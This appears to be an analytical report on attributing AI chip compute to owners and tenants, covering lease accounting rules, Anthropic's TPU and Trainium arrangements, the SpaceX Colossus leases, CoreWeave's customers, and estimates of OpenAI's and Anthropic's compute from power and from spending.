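Loans are simpler. A company that pledges its own cluster as collateral gives the lender a claim on the chips if the company defaults, but the company still owns them until the lender enforces that claim. Until then, the entry in an ownership tally should stay the same.

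### Accounting rules for leases

Accountants have a stricter test for rented equipment, which can give a different answer from Epoch AI's. The international standard, IFRS 16, and its American counterpart, ASC 842, define a lease as a contract that gives a customer the right to control the use of an identified asset for a period in exchange for payment.

An asset is identified if the contract specifies particular equipment, directly or by implication, and the supplier has no substantive right to substitute other equipment. A substitution right is substantive if the supplier could use it in practice and would benefit from doing so. The customer controls the asset's use if it gets substantially all the economic benefit during the period and decides how and for what purpose the equipment runs, even if the supplier operates and maintains the machines.

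The full terms of OpenAI's contract with Oracle at Abilene aren't public. If it gives OpenAI all the chips in eight named buildings, bars Oracle from moving the work elsewhere, and lets OpenAI decide which models to train, the contract would contain a lease. ASC 842 would then require OpenAI to record a "right-of-use" asset and a liability equal to the present value of its payments. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* describes the same requirement for Anthropic. Epoch AI would still credit all those chips to Oracle.

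Suppose instead that the contract promises only a certain amount of computing, which Oracle can supply from any of its sites and move around as it likes. OpenAI would be buying a service, and its accounts would show no leased chips. Epoch AI's entry would be the same in both cases.

The two approaches can also diverge on the owner's side. Under American rules, the owner generally treats a lease that covers the major part of an asset's life as a sale, and official guidance offers 75% as a reasonable threshold. A five-year lease on new chips with a six-year life covers 83%. The owner would then normally stop listing the chips as equipment on its balance sheet and record the payments it is due instead, while keeping legal title. A tracker who looked only for equipment in the owner's accounts would miss these chips.

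Lease accounting is useful evidence about who can use a cluster, but it can't replace an ownership tally. Its totals are in dollars and often combine chips with buildings. It also starts counting a lease when the equipment becomes available. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that, as of June 30, 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Converting that sum into chips would credit Anthropic with hardware that it did not own and could not yet use.

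### Trainium, TPUs and Anthropic's orders

Custom chips are usually easier to assign than Nvidia's, because the company that designs them also uses them in its own data centers. Epoch AI credits all Trainium chips to Amazon, since it knows of no direct sales to outside customers. It credits all TPUs to Google through the end of 2025. TPUs then became harder to assign because Google, according to SemiAnalysis, had decided to sell TPU systems to outside customers as well as rent them out.

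Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of TPUv7 racks from Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs and supplies them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic places $21 billion order for Google chips via Broadcom*. The New Indian divides the total into a $10 billion order and an $11 billion order due for delivery in late 2026.

Epoch AI assumes that Broadcom delivered little or nothing to Anthropic in 2025, because Broadcom's executives mentioned only orders in December. In March 2026, chief executive Hock Tan said that Anthropic was "off to a very good start" toward 1 gigawatt of TPU compute for the year. Epoch AI inferred that deliveries might have begun and set a loose upper limit of 250 megawatts for the first quarter. The full gigawatt would be about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100 equivalents.

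Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. This later figure confirms that TPUs were arriving in large numbers, but it covers all of Broadcom's TPU shipments, so it doesn't show how many went to Anthropic.

Who owns the chips is a separate question, and published accounts point to three different owners. In April 2026, Epoch AI expected Anthropic to buy TPUs directly and to own 10–20% of the year's production. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027* places the 2026 gigawatt under Anthropic's agreement with Google Cloud, which would suggest Google owns the chips and rents them out. The third possible owner is a special-purpose company, which investors create for a single transaction.

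Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes such a company. AI XPV Platform borrows from investors, buys more than 1 gigawatt of TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Lenders committed $34.5 billion, which they release in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. The first racks were being deployed by August 2026. Anthropic's payments repay the debt, and the racks serve as collateral. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale, and Broadcom covers part of any remaining loss.

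These racks probably include some that Anthropic ordered in 2025, given the similar size and timing, although Epoch AI doesn't link this deal to that order. The special-purpose company holds title to the racks in this deal. Cape Fear Advisors also concludes that the company owns the hardware and carries the debt, and puts the investors' own stake at about $800 million. Broadcom's guarantee of much of the debt doesn't make it the owner.

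Anthropic's spending also suggests that it has bought few TPUs outright. Global Data Center Hub, citing Anthropic's stock market filing, reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. At $35,000 a chip, the price implied by $21 billion for a gigawatt, that would have paid for fewer than 14,000 TPUs even if Anthropic had bought nothing else. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the same filing lists $161.2 billion of Broadcom equipment leases.

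Later deals continue the pattern. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters article from October 2026, describes a $125.2 billion commitment to lease TPU capacity for five years. EconoTimes' *Banks Announce $63 Billion Financing Arrangement for Anthropic* (2026) reports a financing announced that month that again puts a special-purpose company between the supplier and Anthropic, with first deliveries in 2027. Trackers once expected planned purchases to make Anthropic a major chip owner, but those purchases have largely become leases.

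Epoch AI's published rules don't clearly cover this arrangement. Its rule for rented compute credits the cloud company, but AI XPV Platform isn't a cloud company. Its treatment of joint ventures favors the technology company, which here would mean Anthropic. Crediting Anthropic could be reasonable because the special-purpose company exists only to buy these racks and lease them out, and Anthropic will have them for most of their useful life. But crediting Anthropic with leased TPUs while crediting Oracle with the chips at Abilene would treat two long rentals differently, and Anthropic wouldn't automatically keep the racks when the lease ended.

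It is cleaner to list AI XPV Platform as the owner and Anthropic as the user. A tracker who wants to show only technology companies can group the chips under Anthropic, but should label them as leased. This choice could affect the attribution of up to about 1.4 million H100e of 2026 deliveries. Either way, the tracker should exclude the chips from Google's total unless they turn out to be part of the Google Cloud agreement.

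Under another American standard, ASC 810, Anthropic would have to include the special-purpose company in its own accounts if it both directed the activities that most affect that company's results and was exposed to its significant losses or gains. Global Data Center Hub describes Anthropic's contracted capacity as sitting on other companies' balance sheets, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't consolidate the special-purpose company. If it did, the racks and the debt would appear in Anthropic's accounts, but their legal ownership wouldn't change.

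The evidence that OpenAI owns chips is weaker still. In spring 2026, Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI was reportedly interested in investing in its own compute. Broadcom and its financial partners intend their leasing platform to serve OpenAI too, but a deal like Anthropic's would let OpenAI use the chips without owning them. A tracker therefore needs more than an announced deployment to count chips as owned by OpenAI. It needs evidence that OpenAI bought the hardware and that the supplier delivered it.

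## Recording who rents a known cluster, and how much of it

A tally of compute by user requires each cluster's tenant and the tenant's share of the chips, as well as the cluster's owner. In AI Data Centers, fewer sites have a named user than a named owner, and Epoch AI warns that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal the tenant's share.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

Three documents about Anthropic's lease from SpaceX show how much the type of evidence matters. When the companies announced the deal in May 2026, they described access to the full capacity of Colossus 1, with more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs (Quartz, 2026). Two weeks later, SpaceX published the prospectus for its stock market listing. The software developer Willison (2026) quoted its description of access "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II" for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029.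 A tracker who had stopped at the announcement would have missed the second campus. The prospectus gave no chip count, but SpaceX added one in an amended version. The investment newsletter robonomics, in *SpaceX*, quotes the count as approximately 325,000 Nvidia GPUs.

An announcement is good evidence that a lease exists but weaker evidence of its size, since the companies choose which numbers to publish. False statements in a securities filing carry legal penalties, and filings often include prices, start dates and notice periods. But companies disclose only what they think investors need, and they may withhold the customer's name. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reports that one buyer, "Customer B", supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Customer B was probably Anthropic, because Anthropic was already paying for its capacity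 and Google's full payments didn't start until October.

Permits are better for sizing a site than for finding its tenant. Data centers usually have backup diesel generators, which need an air quality permit, and the application may list the generators' power, the planned buildings and the facility's owner. The total generator power gives a rough idea of how much capacity there is to rent, although some large sites have backup for only part of their load. A tenant that rents chips inside the building has no particular reason to appear in the application.

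Satellite images also don't show who rents a cluster. Epoch AI learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, searched images of the county, and confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with Amazon's in Indiana. The buildings' design was enough to identify Amazon, but it couldn't have identified a tenant such as Anthropic, whose name isn't on the roof and usually isn't on the permit.

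### Confidence labels and dated records

Epoch AI marks each owner and user in AI Data Centers as "confident", "likely" or "speculative". At Abilene, it marks both Oracle and OpenAI as "confident". Epoch AI doesn't attach probabilities to these labels, so they give no basis for adding, say, 70% of a "likely" site's compute to a lab's total. It is safer to total the confident entries first and then show how much the likely and speculative ones would add.

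The labels can matter a great deal. QTS Cedar Rapids, a very large campus under construction, had no recorded owner or user until October 30, 2026, when Epoch AI listed Meta as both, marked speculative. Epoch AI also cut the site's projected compute that day, from about 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e, according to its *AI data centers updates*. The lower figure is still about as much as Meta owned in total at the end of 2025. Once the campus is complete, anyone who ignores the label would add that much compute to Meta's total based on a guess.

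Dates are just as important. Epoch AI's table of the largest data centers lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in September 2024, twenty months before the lease, apparently because it applies each site's present user to all its past dates. A reader who used the table to total each developer's compute at the end of 2025 would wrongly count about 280,000 H100e under Anthropic instead of xAI, inflating Anthropic's total of roughly 1.2 million by almost a quarter.

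Epoch AI's table of dated chip batches avoids this error. Each record gives the running total for one type of chip at one site, which holds until the next record for that type. Adding the records together therefore counts some chips more than once. Abilene's count of B300 chips rose from 100,800 to 201,600 and then to 302,400 during 2026, so the campus has 302,400 of them, not the 604,800 that the three records add up to.

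A tracker would show the change of tenant at Colossus 1 by entering the same chips again in May 2026 with Anthropic as the user. A batch that several tenants share is harder to record, because Epoch AI identifies each record by chip type, site and date and gives it a single text field for the user, with no obvious place for each tenant's share.

### Project Rainier and Amazon's Mississippi sites

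Project Rainier is Amazon's program to supply Anthropic with data centers full of Trainium chips. Its main campus, in New Carlisle, Indiana, is about as clear a single-tenant case as trackers are likely to find without seeing a contract. Epoch AI estimates that it had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at the end of 2025. Numerous reports describe the campus as built for Anthropic, and Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is the sole or predominant user. Crediting Anthropic with the whole site is reasonable, but if Amazon kept a tenth of the chips for other customers, the count would be 47,000 H100e too high.

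The evidence for attributing Amazon's large Mississippi site, which had about 200,000 H100e at the time, to Anthropic is weaker. It depends on a claim by at least one industry analyst that the site uses Trainium chips and serves Anthropic. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic is probably the only user, though this is less obvious than in Indiana. From the two sites together, Epoch AI infers that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium. The low end of that range is little more than Indiana's capacity alone, and the high end includes nearly all the capacity of both sites.

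Amazon's own figures suggest that the top of the range may be too high. Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026. If the Mississippi site also used Trainium2, it had about 300,000 chips, and the two sites together had about a million. Attributing both sites entirely to Anthropic would leave less than 30% of Amazon's Trainium2 chips for Amazon's own work and all its other customers. That is possible, since Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer, but Epoch AI's rough check based on Anthropic's power capacity puts Anthropic's share closer to 58%.

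The Mississippi question has grown more important since then, because the less certain attribution there could now involve almost as much compute as the strong one at New Carlisle. New Carlisle reached 818,000 H100e in October 2026. In mid-2026, Epoch AI projected that the first Mississippi site, which it calls Amazon Madison Mega Site, would reach about 510,000 in September, and it gave a figure of about 170,000 for a second site at Ridgeland. Its table lists "Anthropic" as the user of all three campuses without the confidence labels.

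### The Colossus ledger

SpaceX's two campuses are the best example of a partial lease, because SpaceX has published an unusual amount about its contracts. The calculation starts with all the compute on both campuses in mid-2026 and subtracts what other companies rent. The remainder is available to SpaceXAI and to Cursor, a coding-tool company that SpaceX bought in 2026 and whose compute Epoch AI expects to group with SpaceXAI's. The table lists the best-documented leases first rather than in the order they began.

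| Entry | Start | H100e | Left for SpaceXAI | Evidence for the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both campuses | Mid-2026 | 1.39 million | 1.39 million | Company statements and Epoch AI's estimates |
| Colossus 1, to Anthropic | May | 280,000 | 1.11 million | Announcement of a lease on the full site |
| 110,000 GPUs, to Google | October | 280,000 | 830,000 | Chip count in a filing, chip type presumed |
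| Part of Colossus 2, to Anthropic | May | 240,000–265,000 | 570,000–590,000 | Inferred from a combined chip count |
| Part of Colossus 2, to Reflection | July | 45,000–60,000 | 510,000–550,000 | Inferred from price |

The first two subtractions are fairly safe, and they leave SpaceXAI with at most about 830,000 H100e on the two campuses. Epoch AI stops there because it has no separate figure for Anthropic's part of Colossus 2.

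The amended prospectus makes it possible to estimate how much of Colossus 2 Anthropic rents. robonomics assumes that Anthropic has all of Colossus 1, with its 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s. Subtracting those 230,000 chips from the 325,000 in the contracts leaves 95,000 in Colossus 2, or 240,000 H100e at about 2.53 H100e per Blackwell chip. Using the announcement's "over 220,000" for Colossus 1 instead would leave up to 105,000 chips, or about 265,000 H100e. The estimate seems sound as long as the 325,000 includes all of Colossus 1, which is the natural reading of SpaceX's wording.

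The Reflection lease is harder to size because there is no chip count. Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, agreed to pay $150 million a month from July 2026 for GB300 chips and other hardware in Colossus 2, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). A tracker has to estimate the amount of compute from the prices in the other two contracts. Google pays about $3,300 a month for each H100e, and Anthropic pays about $2,400 if the estimate of its share of Colossus 2 is right. At those prices, Reflection's payment would rent between 45,000 and 62,000 H100e.

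robonomics gets a much larger figure for Reflection, 140 to 250 megawatts, but the arithmetic appears to be wrong. It matches dividing the payments over the whole contract, $6.3 billion, by what SpaceX earns per gigawatt in a single year. Dividing Reflection's yearly payment of $1.8 billion by the same rates gives only about 40 to 70 megawatts.

Anthropic's lease payment of $1.25 billion a month covers more than Colossus 1, though Bavto (2026), writing for the data center directory Baxtel, describes it as paying for that campus. Dividing the full payment by Colossus 1's capacity gives about $4,500 per H100e each month, nearly twice the rate for everything the contracts cover. A tracker who used the higher rate to estimate the size of other leases would underestimate them all.

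### Later changes at Colossus

The starting figure still held in late November 2026, when Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.112 million H100e, or 1.39 million together with Colossus 1. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.8 million by early 2027, but the leases won't necessarily grow with it.

New contracts are a bigger problem for the ledger. Early in the third quarter, SpaceX signed another $6.7 billion of cloud business for the six months beginning in October, according to Bavto. That is about $1.1 billion a month, enough to rent 340,000 to 460,000 H100e at the rates Google and Anthropic pay. If all of that compute came from chips already installed, SpaceXAI would be left with between 45,000 and 210,000 H100e. That seems too little for a lab that was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 in May.

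Some of the $6.7 billion may be for chips that SpaceX had yet to install, or short contracts may cost more. The $6.7 billion could also overlap with the older deals, because six months of payments from Google and Reflection come to a similar amount, $6.4 billion, but SpaceX signed both deals before the quarter began. Until SpaceX names the customers or gives a chip count, the figure of 510,000 to 550,000 is best treated as an upper limit on what SpaceXAI has from the current campuses.

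SpaceX's total AI revenue suggests that the leases were running on a large scale, but it can't show how much came from each customer. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that this revenue rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third. At their full rates, Anthropic's and Reflection's contracts would account for $4.2 billion of the third-quarter total. The rest includes Google's early payments and revenue from Grok, Cursor and the social network X.

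The end dates in these contracts are weak evidence about future use. Anthropic's contract runs to May 2029, but under the amended terms either side can end it with 90 days' notice after the first three months. Google's has the same notice period from the end of December 2026. Neither Anthropic nor its landlord has committed to Anthropic using Colossus 1 until 2029, so a tracker should not assume that it will. The tracker should check these entries every quarter and record the date of each check.

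### CoreWeave's customers

When a cloud company doesn't name its tenants, its figures on customer concentration can still help put a limit on estimates of how much a tenant uses. One customer supplied 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and 45% in early 2026, which fits Microsoft, long its dominant customer. In the first quarter of 2026, another customer, almost certainly OpenAI, supplied 20%, and no other customer exceeded 10%.

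That last fact limits how much compute Meta could have been renting from CoreWeave. Meta had signed a $14.2 billion contract lasting to the end of 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. CoreWeave's revenue for the quarter was about $2 billion, so Meta can have paid at most $200 million, or $800 million at a yearly rate. At Epoch AI's middle estimate of the price Meta pays, $1.34 per H100e-hour, that would rent about 68,000 H100e, while the full contract would rent about 196,000. Crediting Meta with the whole contract at signing would therefore have been far too early.

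The limit applies to Meta's average use over the quarter, and the total on the last day could have been much higher. If Meta's chips had all started work on March 1, a payment of $200 million for that month would be a yearly rate of $2.4 billion, slightly more than the full contract. Revenue alone can't rule out that Meta had all its CoreWeave capacity by March 31, although CoreWeave indicated that it was still ramping up.

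Reading shares of revenue as shares of chips is also risky. Microsoft's 45% was about $900 million for the quarter. At the prices Epoch AI assumes for CoreWeave, $2 an hour for older chips and $3 for newer ones, that would be enough to rent about 208,000 H100s or 139,000 Blackwells, and the Blackwells would provide about 350,000 H100e. A tracker who knows the payment but not the chip generation could therefore be off by two-thirds in estimating compute.

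### Resale chains

CoreWeave's filing covers only the companies that pay CoreWeave, and Microsoft may pass its capacity on to its own customers, including OpenAI. OpenAI's use of CoreWeave's hardware could therefore account for 20% to 65% of the revenue. The low end assumes Microsoft passes none of its capacity on to OpenAI, and the high end assumes it passes on all of it.

Suppose CoreWeave owns 100,000 H100e of chips and rents them all to Microsoft, which rents 60,000 H100e to OpenAI. CoreWeave could truthfully claim 100,000, Microsoft 100,000 and OpenAI 60,000, for a total of 260,000. An ownership tally should credit CoreWeave with 100,000. A use tally should credit OpenAI with 60,000 and Microsoft with the 40,000 it kept. Microsoft's role as a reseller is worth recording in a separate field that doesn't count toward either total.

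The second step in the chain is usually missing. Epoch AI lists Microsoft as the user of CoreWeave's Helios campus, which Epoch expects to reach 480,000 H100e by 2028, and of chips that the neocloud Nscale owns at Sines in Portugal. Microsoft both develops its own models and runs a cloud, so neither entry shows who will ultimately use the chips. "Microsoft or its customers" would be a more accurate entry.

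Google's lease at Colossus 2 raises the same question. In the passage that robonomics quotes, SpaceX agrees that the customer keeps the rights to its AI models and data, but doesn't specify which part of Google will use the chips. They could go to Google DeepMind, other Google products, or Google's cloud customers. The contract justifies subtracting 280,000 H100e from SpaceXAI's total, but adding them to Google DeepMind's would be a guess.

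Chip makers occasionally disclose something about the companies that rent their chips through cloud providers. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia wrote that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from its customers. OpenAI describes itself with the same phrase. The statement is strong evidence that OpenAI is a very large user of chips it doesn't buy, but Nvidia gave no percentage and named no cluster, so a tracker can't use it to record who uses a site or what share a tenant rents.

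### How to record a partial lease

A tracker can attribute all of a shared site's compute to its main tenant, split it among the tenants by fraction, or record a range for each tenant. These methods give very different results for Colossus 2 in late 2026, even before accounting for contracts whose customers are still unnamed.

| Method | SpaceXAI | Anthropic | Google | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
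| Whole site to the main tenant | 1.11 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-estimate fractions | 540,000 (49%) | 240,000 (22%) | 280,000 (25%) | 50,000 (4%) |
| Range | 510,000–550,000 | 240,000–265,000 | 280,000 | 45,000–60,000 |

The first method works for New Carlisle or Abilene, where one tenant has all or nearly all of the chips. At Colossus 2, it credits SpaceXAI with twice the compute it probably has there. Crediting the whole site to every named user causes a larger error. Epoch AI's mid-2026 table lists SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2, so a sum by user would count its 1.1 million H100e as 3.3 million.

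Fractions give a usable total, but they go out of date as a site grows. Google's 110,000 chips are 25% of Colossus 2 today and would be 15% of a campus with 1.8 million H100e. If a contract specifies a number of chips, the tracker should store that number and calculate the percentage when needed. It makes sense to store a percentage only if the tenant has rented a fixed share of whatever the site contains.

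When the contract doesn't specify the split, the most honest entry is a range for each tenant, provided the tenants' shares still sum to the site's total. The high ends in the table add up to more than Colossus 2 contains, so they can't all be true at once. If Anthropic has more, someone else must have less. Some ranges are too wide to help. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Atlanta has 769,000 H100e, and Epoch AI lists OpenAI and Microsoft as its users with no split, so OpenAI's share could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost everything. Recording half for each would look precise but have no evidence behind it. It is better to leave the site undivided and estimate OpenAI's total from company-wide figures.

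## Estimating a tenant's total when its clusters are not public

Adding up the clusters that trackers can identify gives a minimum for a tenant's compute, which can be far below the actual total. At the end of 2025, Abilene was the only Stargate campus in operation and had about 250,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's total on that date at 1.74 million, about seven times as much. Anthropic's compute was more concentrated. Amazon's Trainium campuses in Indiana and Mississippi probably gave it 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, roughly half of its estimated 1.19 million. A tracker who counted only these three campuses would credit Anthropic with at least twice as much compute as OpenAI, although Anthropic probably had about a third less.

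Much of the rest is probably in cloud data centers that serve many customers and whose tenants are not public. Epoch AI therefore estimates each company's total from a figure that covers all its sites, either the power its computers can draw or the money it spends renting them.

### Converting OpenAI's power to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five labs to have published its capacity in gigawatts over several years. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025. She didn't specify whether these were averages or year-end figures, but an OpenAI chart reproduced by Epoch AI labels them as year-end figures and marks the 2025 figure as an estimate.

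Friar also didn't say whether she meant IT power or facility power. Epoch AI gives IT power a 90% probability, partly because technology companies usually quote IT power. In the other 10% of cases, it divides OpenAI's figure by between 1.1 and 1.7 to get IT power. Epoch also argues that reading 1.9 GW as facility power would leave OpenAI with surprisingly little compute, just over 1 million H100e, and that the IT reading agrees better with OpenAI's spending. The argument is sensible, but it means the power and spending estimates aren't fully independent.

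Rounding matters most for the earliest year. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 GW can introduce an error of up to 50 megawatts, which is 25% of 0.2 GW but less than 3% of 1.9 GW. After allowing for rounding, the two meanings of power and possible errors in OpenAI's own count, Epoch AI estimates 1,950 megawatts of IT power at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291 megawatts.

To work out which chips used that power, Epoch AI assumes, as with CoreWeave, that each year's additions matched Nvidia's sales outside China, here with a delay of half a quarter to two quarters. Because OpenAI mostly signs long contracts, Epoch AI adds the new chips to the fleet without removing the older ones.

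The chip mix has to be expressed as shares of power, because newer chips draw more. Epoch AI gives a simplified example in which Nvidia sells a million H100s that need 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s that need 1,000. The H100s account for 60% of the power, so a company that added 100 megawatts that year would have added 60 megawatts of H100s and 40 of A100s.

In its actual calculation, Epoch AI divides the power of a standard server by the number of chips inside, then adds about 14% for networking and other IT equipment. An H100's share of its server's power is 1,275 watts, or about 1,453 watts with that addition. The table shows how much computing each megawatt supplies, including for the two other kinds of chip that Anthropic uses in large numbers.

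| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 (Hopper) | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 688 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1,210 |
| Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | 754 |
| Google's TPUs, fleet average | Varies | Varies | 1,009 |

The first two rows are enough for a rough estimate of OpenAI's total. In Epoch AI's model, OpenAI had about 1.48 Hoppers for every Blackwell at the end of 2025. Together, one Blackwell and 1.48 Hoppers draw about 4,240 watts and supply 4.01 H100e, or 945 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, 1,950 megawatts would supply 1.84 million H100e. Epoch AI's full model gives a median of 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The median is probably lower mainly because the full model includes A100s, which do less work per watt.

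The estimate depends heavily on the assumed chip mix. OpenAI added about 1,300 megawatts in 2025. It would have ended the year with about 1.28 million H100e if it had filled all of that with Hoppers, or about 1.96 million if it had used GB200s. OpenAI's suppliers may have received Blackwells earlier than Nvidia's average customer, since Abilene opened with them. In that case, the true total would be somewhat above the median.

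Newer chips also explain why OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its electrical power. Its capacity in gigawatts roughly tripled each year, while Epoch AI estimates that its H100e roughly quadrupled each year. The H100e estimate was 103,000 at the end of 2023 and about 17 times that two years later.

Assuming an all-Nvidia mix will be less accurate for later years. OpenAI has agreed to use chips from AMD and Amazon as well as a custom chip from Broadcom, although Epoch AI assumes that none reached a significant scale in 2025. In November 2026, the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD capacity over six years, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026). A tracker would need to convert that capacity separately, using AMD's specifications.

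### Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts

The 2025 power figure for Anthropic, 1.4 GW, is an estimate by its competitor OpenAI. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* (taekim) describes the April 2026 investor memo in which OpenAI compared this estimate with its own 1.9 GW. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI used the comparison to argue that it had a structural lead, when both companies were preparing to list their shares.

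Anthropic's spending, discussed below, suggests less compute than OpenAI's figure of 1.4 GW, even though OpenAI had an obvious reason to make Anthropic look small. It is also unclear how OpenAI arrived at the number or which kind of power it meant. Epoch AI uses a wide range, from about 1.0 to 1.9 GW of IT power, with a median of 1.377 GW.

Epoch AI can't apply OpenAI's chip mix to Anthropic, which uses Nvidia's chips alongside Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The Nvidia and TPU fleets are similarly efficient, so Epoch AI combines them at 977 H100e per megawatt, the midpoint of 945 and 1,009. Trainium2 supplies about 23% less compute per megawatt, so it needs its own term in the estimate.

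No one has published Trainium's share of Anthropic's power. Epoch AI infers 52%, with a range of 35% to 70%, mainly from the size of Project Rainier. The Indiana campus alone had over 600 megawatts, or about 43% of 1.4 GW. The Mississippi site would add roughly 265 megawatts at Trainium2's efficiency, bringing the share to about 62% if Anthropic had all of both sites. With a 1% adjustment for uncertainty about Trainium2's specifications, the calculation is:

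H100e per megawatt = (0.52 × 754 × 1.01) + (0.48 × 977) ≈ 865

Anthropic's total = 1,377 megawatts × 865 ≈ 1.19 million H100e

The 90% interval runs from 842,000 to 1.72 million, mostly because the power figure is uncertain. Epoch AI found that raising Trainium's share from 20% to 80% lowers the median only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million, so a better estimate of the chip mix would narrow the interval much less than a reliable figure in gigawatts would.

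### Converting spending to chips

The spending method doesn't require a power figure, only the tenant's rent and an hourly price:

H100e = yearly rental rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

The rental rate has to be the one that applied at the date of the estimate. Anthropic spent about $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024, according to reporting by The Information that Epoch AI uses. Dividing that by the cost of renting one H100e for a year at $1.95 an hour gives about 146,000 H100e, roughly Anthropic's average fleet during 2024. The fleet was growing quickly, so it was considerably larger by December.

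To find the year-end rate, a tracker needs the next year's spending too. Anthropic's reported bill rose to $6.8 billion in 2025, about 2.7 times as much. If spending grows smoothly by a factor of *g* each year, then:

year-end rate = annual spending × ln(*g*) ÷ (1 − 1/*g*)

Here, ln is the natural logarithm. With *g* at 2.7, the rate at the end of 2024 is about 1.58 times the year's total, or just under $4 billion. Epoch AI assumes that growth probably sped up during 2025, which would mean that less of it had happened by the start of the year. It therefore lowers the rate to $3.58 billion:

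$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100e

The price is the other uncertain input. One-year H100 rentals cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and fell to the low $2s in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic paid less because it signed longer contracts and used cheaper chips, although its bill may also have included other services. The same spending would cover about 272,000 H100e at $1.50 an hour, or 163,000 at $2.50. Epoch AI's 90% interval, which also allows for errors in the spending figures, is 145,000 to 298,000.

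Newer evidence supports Epoch AI's $3.58 billion rate. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, became public on October 26, 2026. Citing the prospectus, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic had $376 million of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue. That is about $944 million for the quarter, or an annual rate of $3.8 billion. The rate at the start of the quarter was probably lower, so Epoch AI's figure looks about right or slightly high.

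### How well the two methods agree for OpenAI

Epoch AI has applied both methods to OpenAI, whose cloud spending reportedly rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025.

| OpenAI's compute | Power method (90% interval) | Spending method (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 H100e (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 H100e (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million H100e (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million H100e (1.14–2.41 million) |

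The 2025 medians differ by 6%, but for 2024 the spending estimate is 32% higher than the power estimate. Rounding explains little of that gap, since using 650 megawatts instead of 600 would raise the power estimate by about 8%. The price OpenAI paid could explain more. Assuming smooth growth, it was spending about $10.2 billion a year by the end of 2024. If that bought only 384,000 H100e, OpenAI was paying about $3 an hour for each, which was the going rate in 2023. That is plausible if it signed many of its contracts that year.

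Epoch AI publishes the power estimates because OpenAI disclosed its capacity directly, while the spending method needs assumptions about the year-end rate and the price. That seems the right choice for OpenAI. The spending estimate is still a useful check on the meaning of "gigawatt", but the close match in 2025 is not independent proof.

Nvidia's statement about its indirect sales to an "AI research and deployment company" provides a looser check. Companies often use 10% of revenue as the threshold for such disclosures. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so OpenAI's 1.74 million would be about 13% of them. The statement is consistent with that total for OpenAI, but it would also be consistent with a total several hundred thousand H100e higher or lower.

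### The gap in Anthropic's figures

Power and spending give different estimates of Anthropic's compute relative to OpenAI's. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, but OpenAI's memo put Anthropic's year-end power at about 74% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending may have grown late in the year, its chips may be less power-efficient or cheaper to rent, or the two figures may cover different things.

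Anthropic's prospectus lets us test the first. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost 160% of its revenue in 2025, or about $7.4 billion given Parekh's revenue figure of $4.6 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the cost for the second quarter of 2026 at $5.6 billion. Parekh reports that this was 300% more than a year earlier, so the cost in the second quarter of 2025 was about $1.4 billion. Adding the first quarter's $944 million gives $2.3 billion for the first half of 2025, which leaves about $5 billion for the second half.

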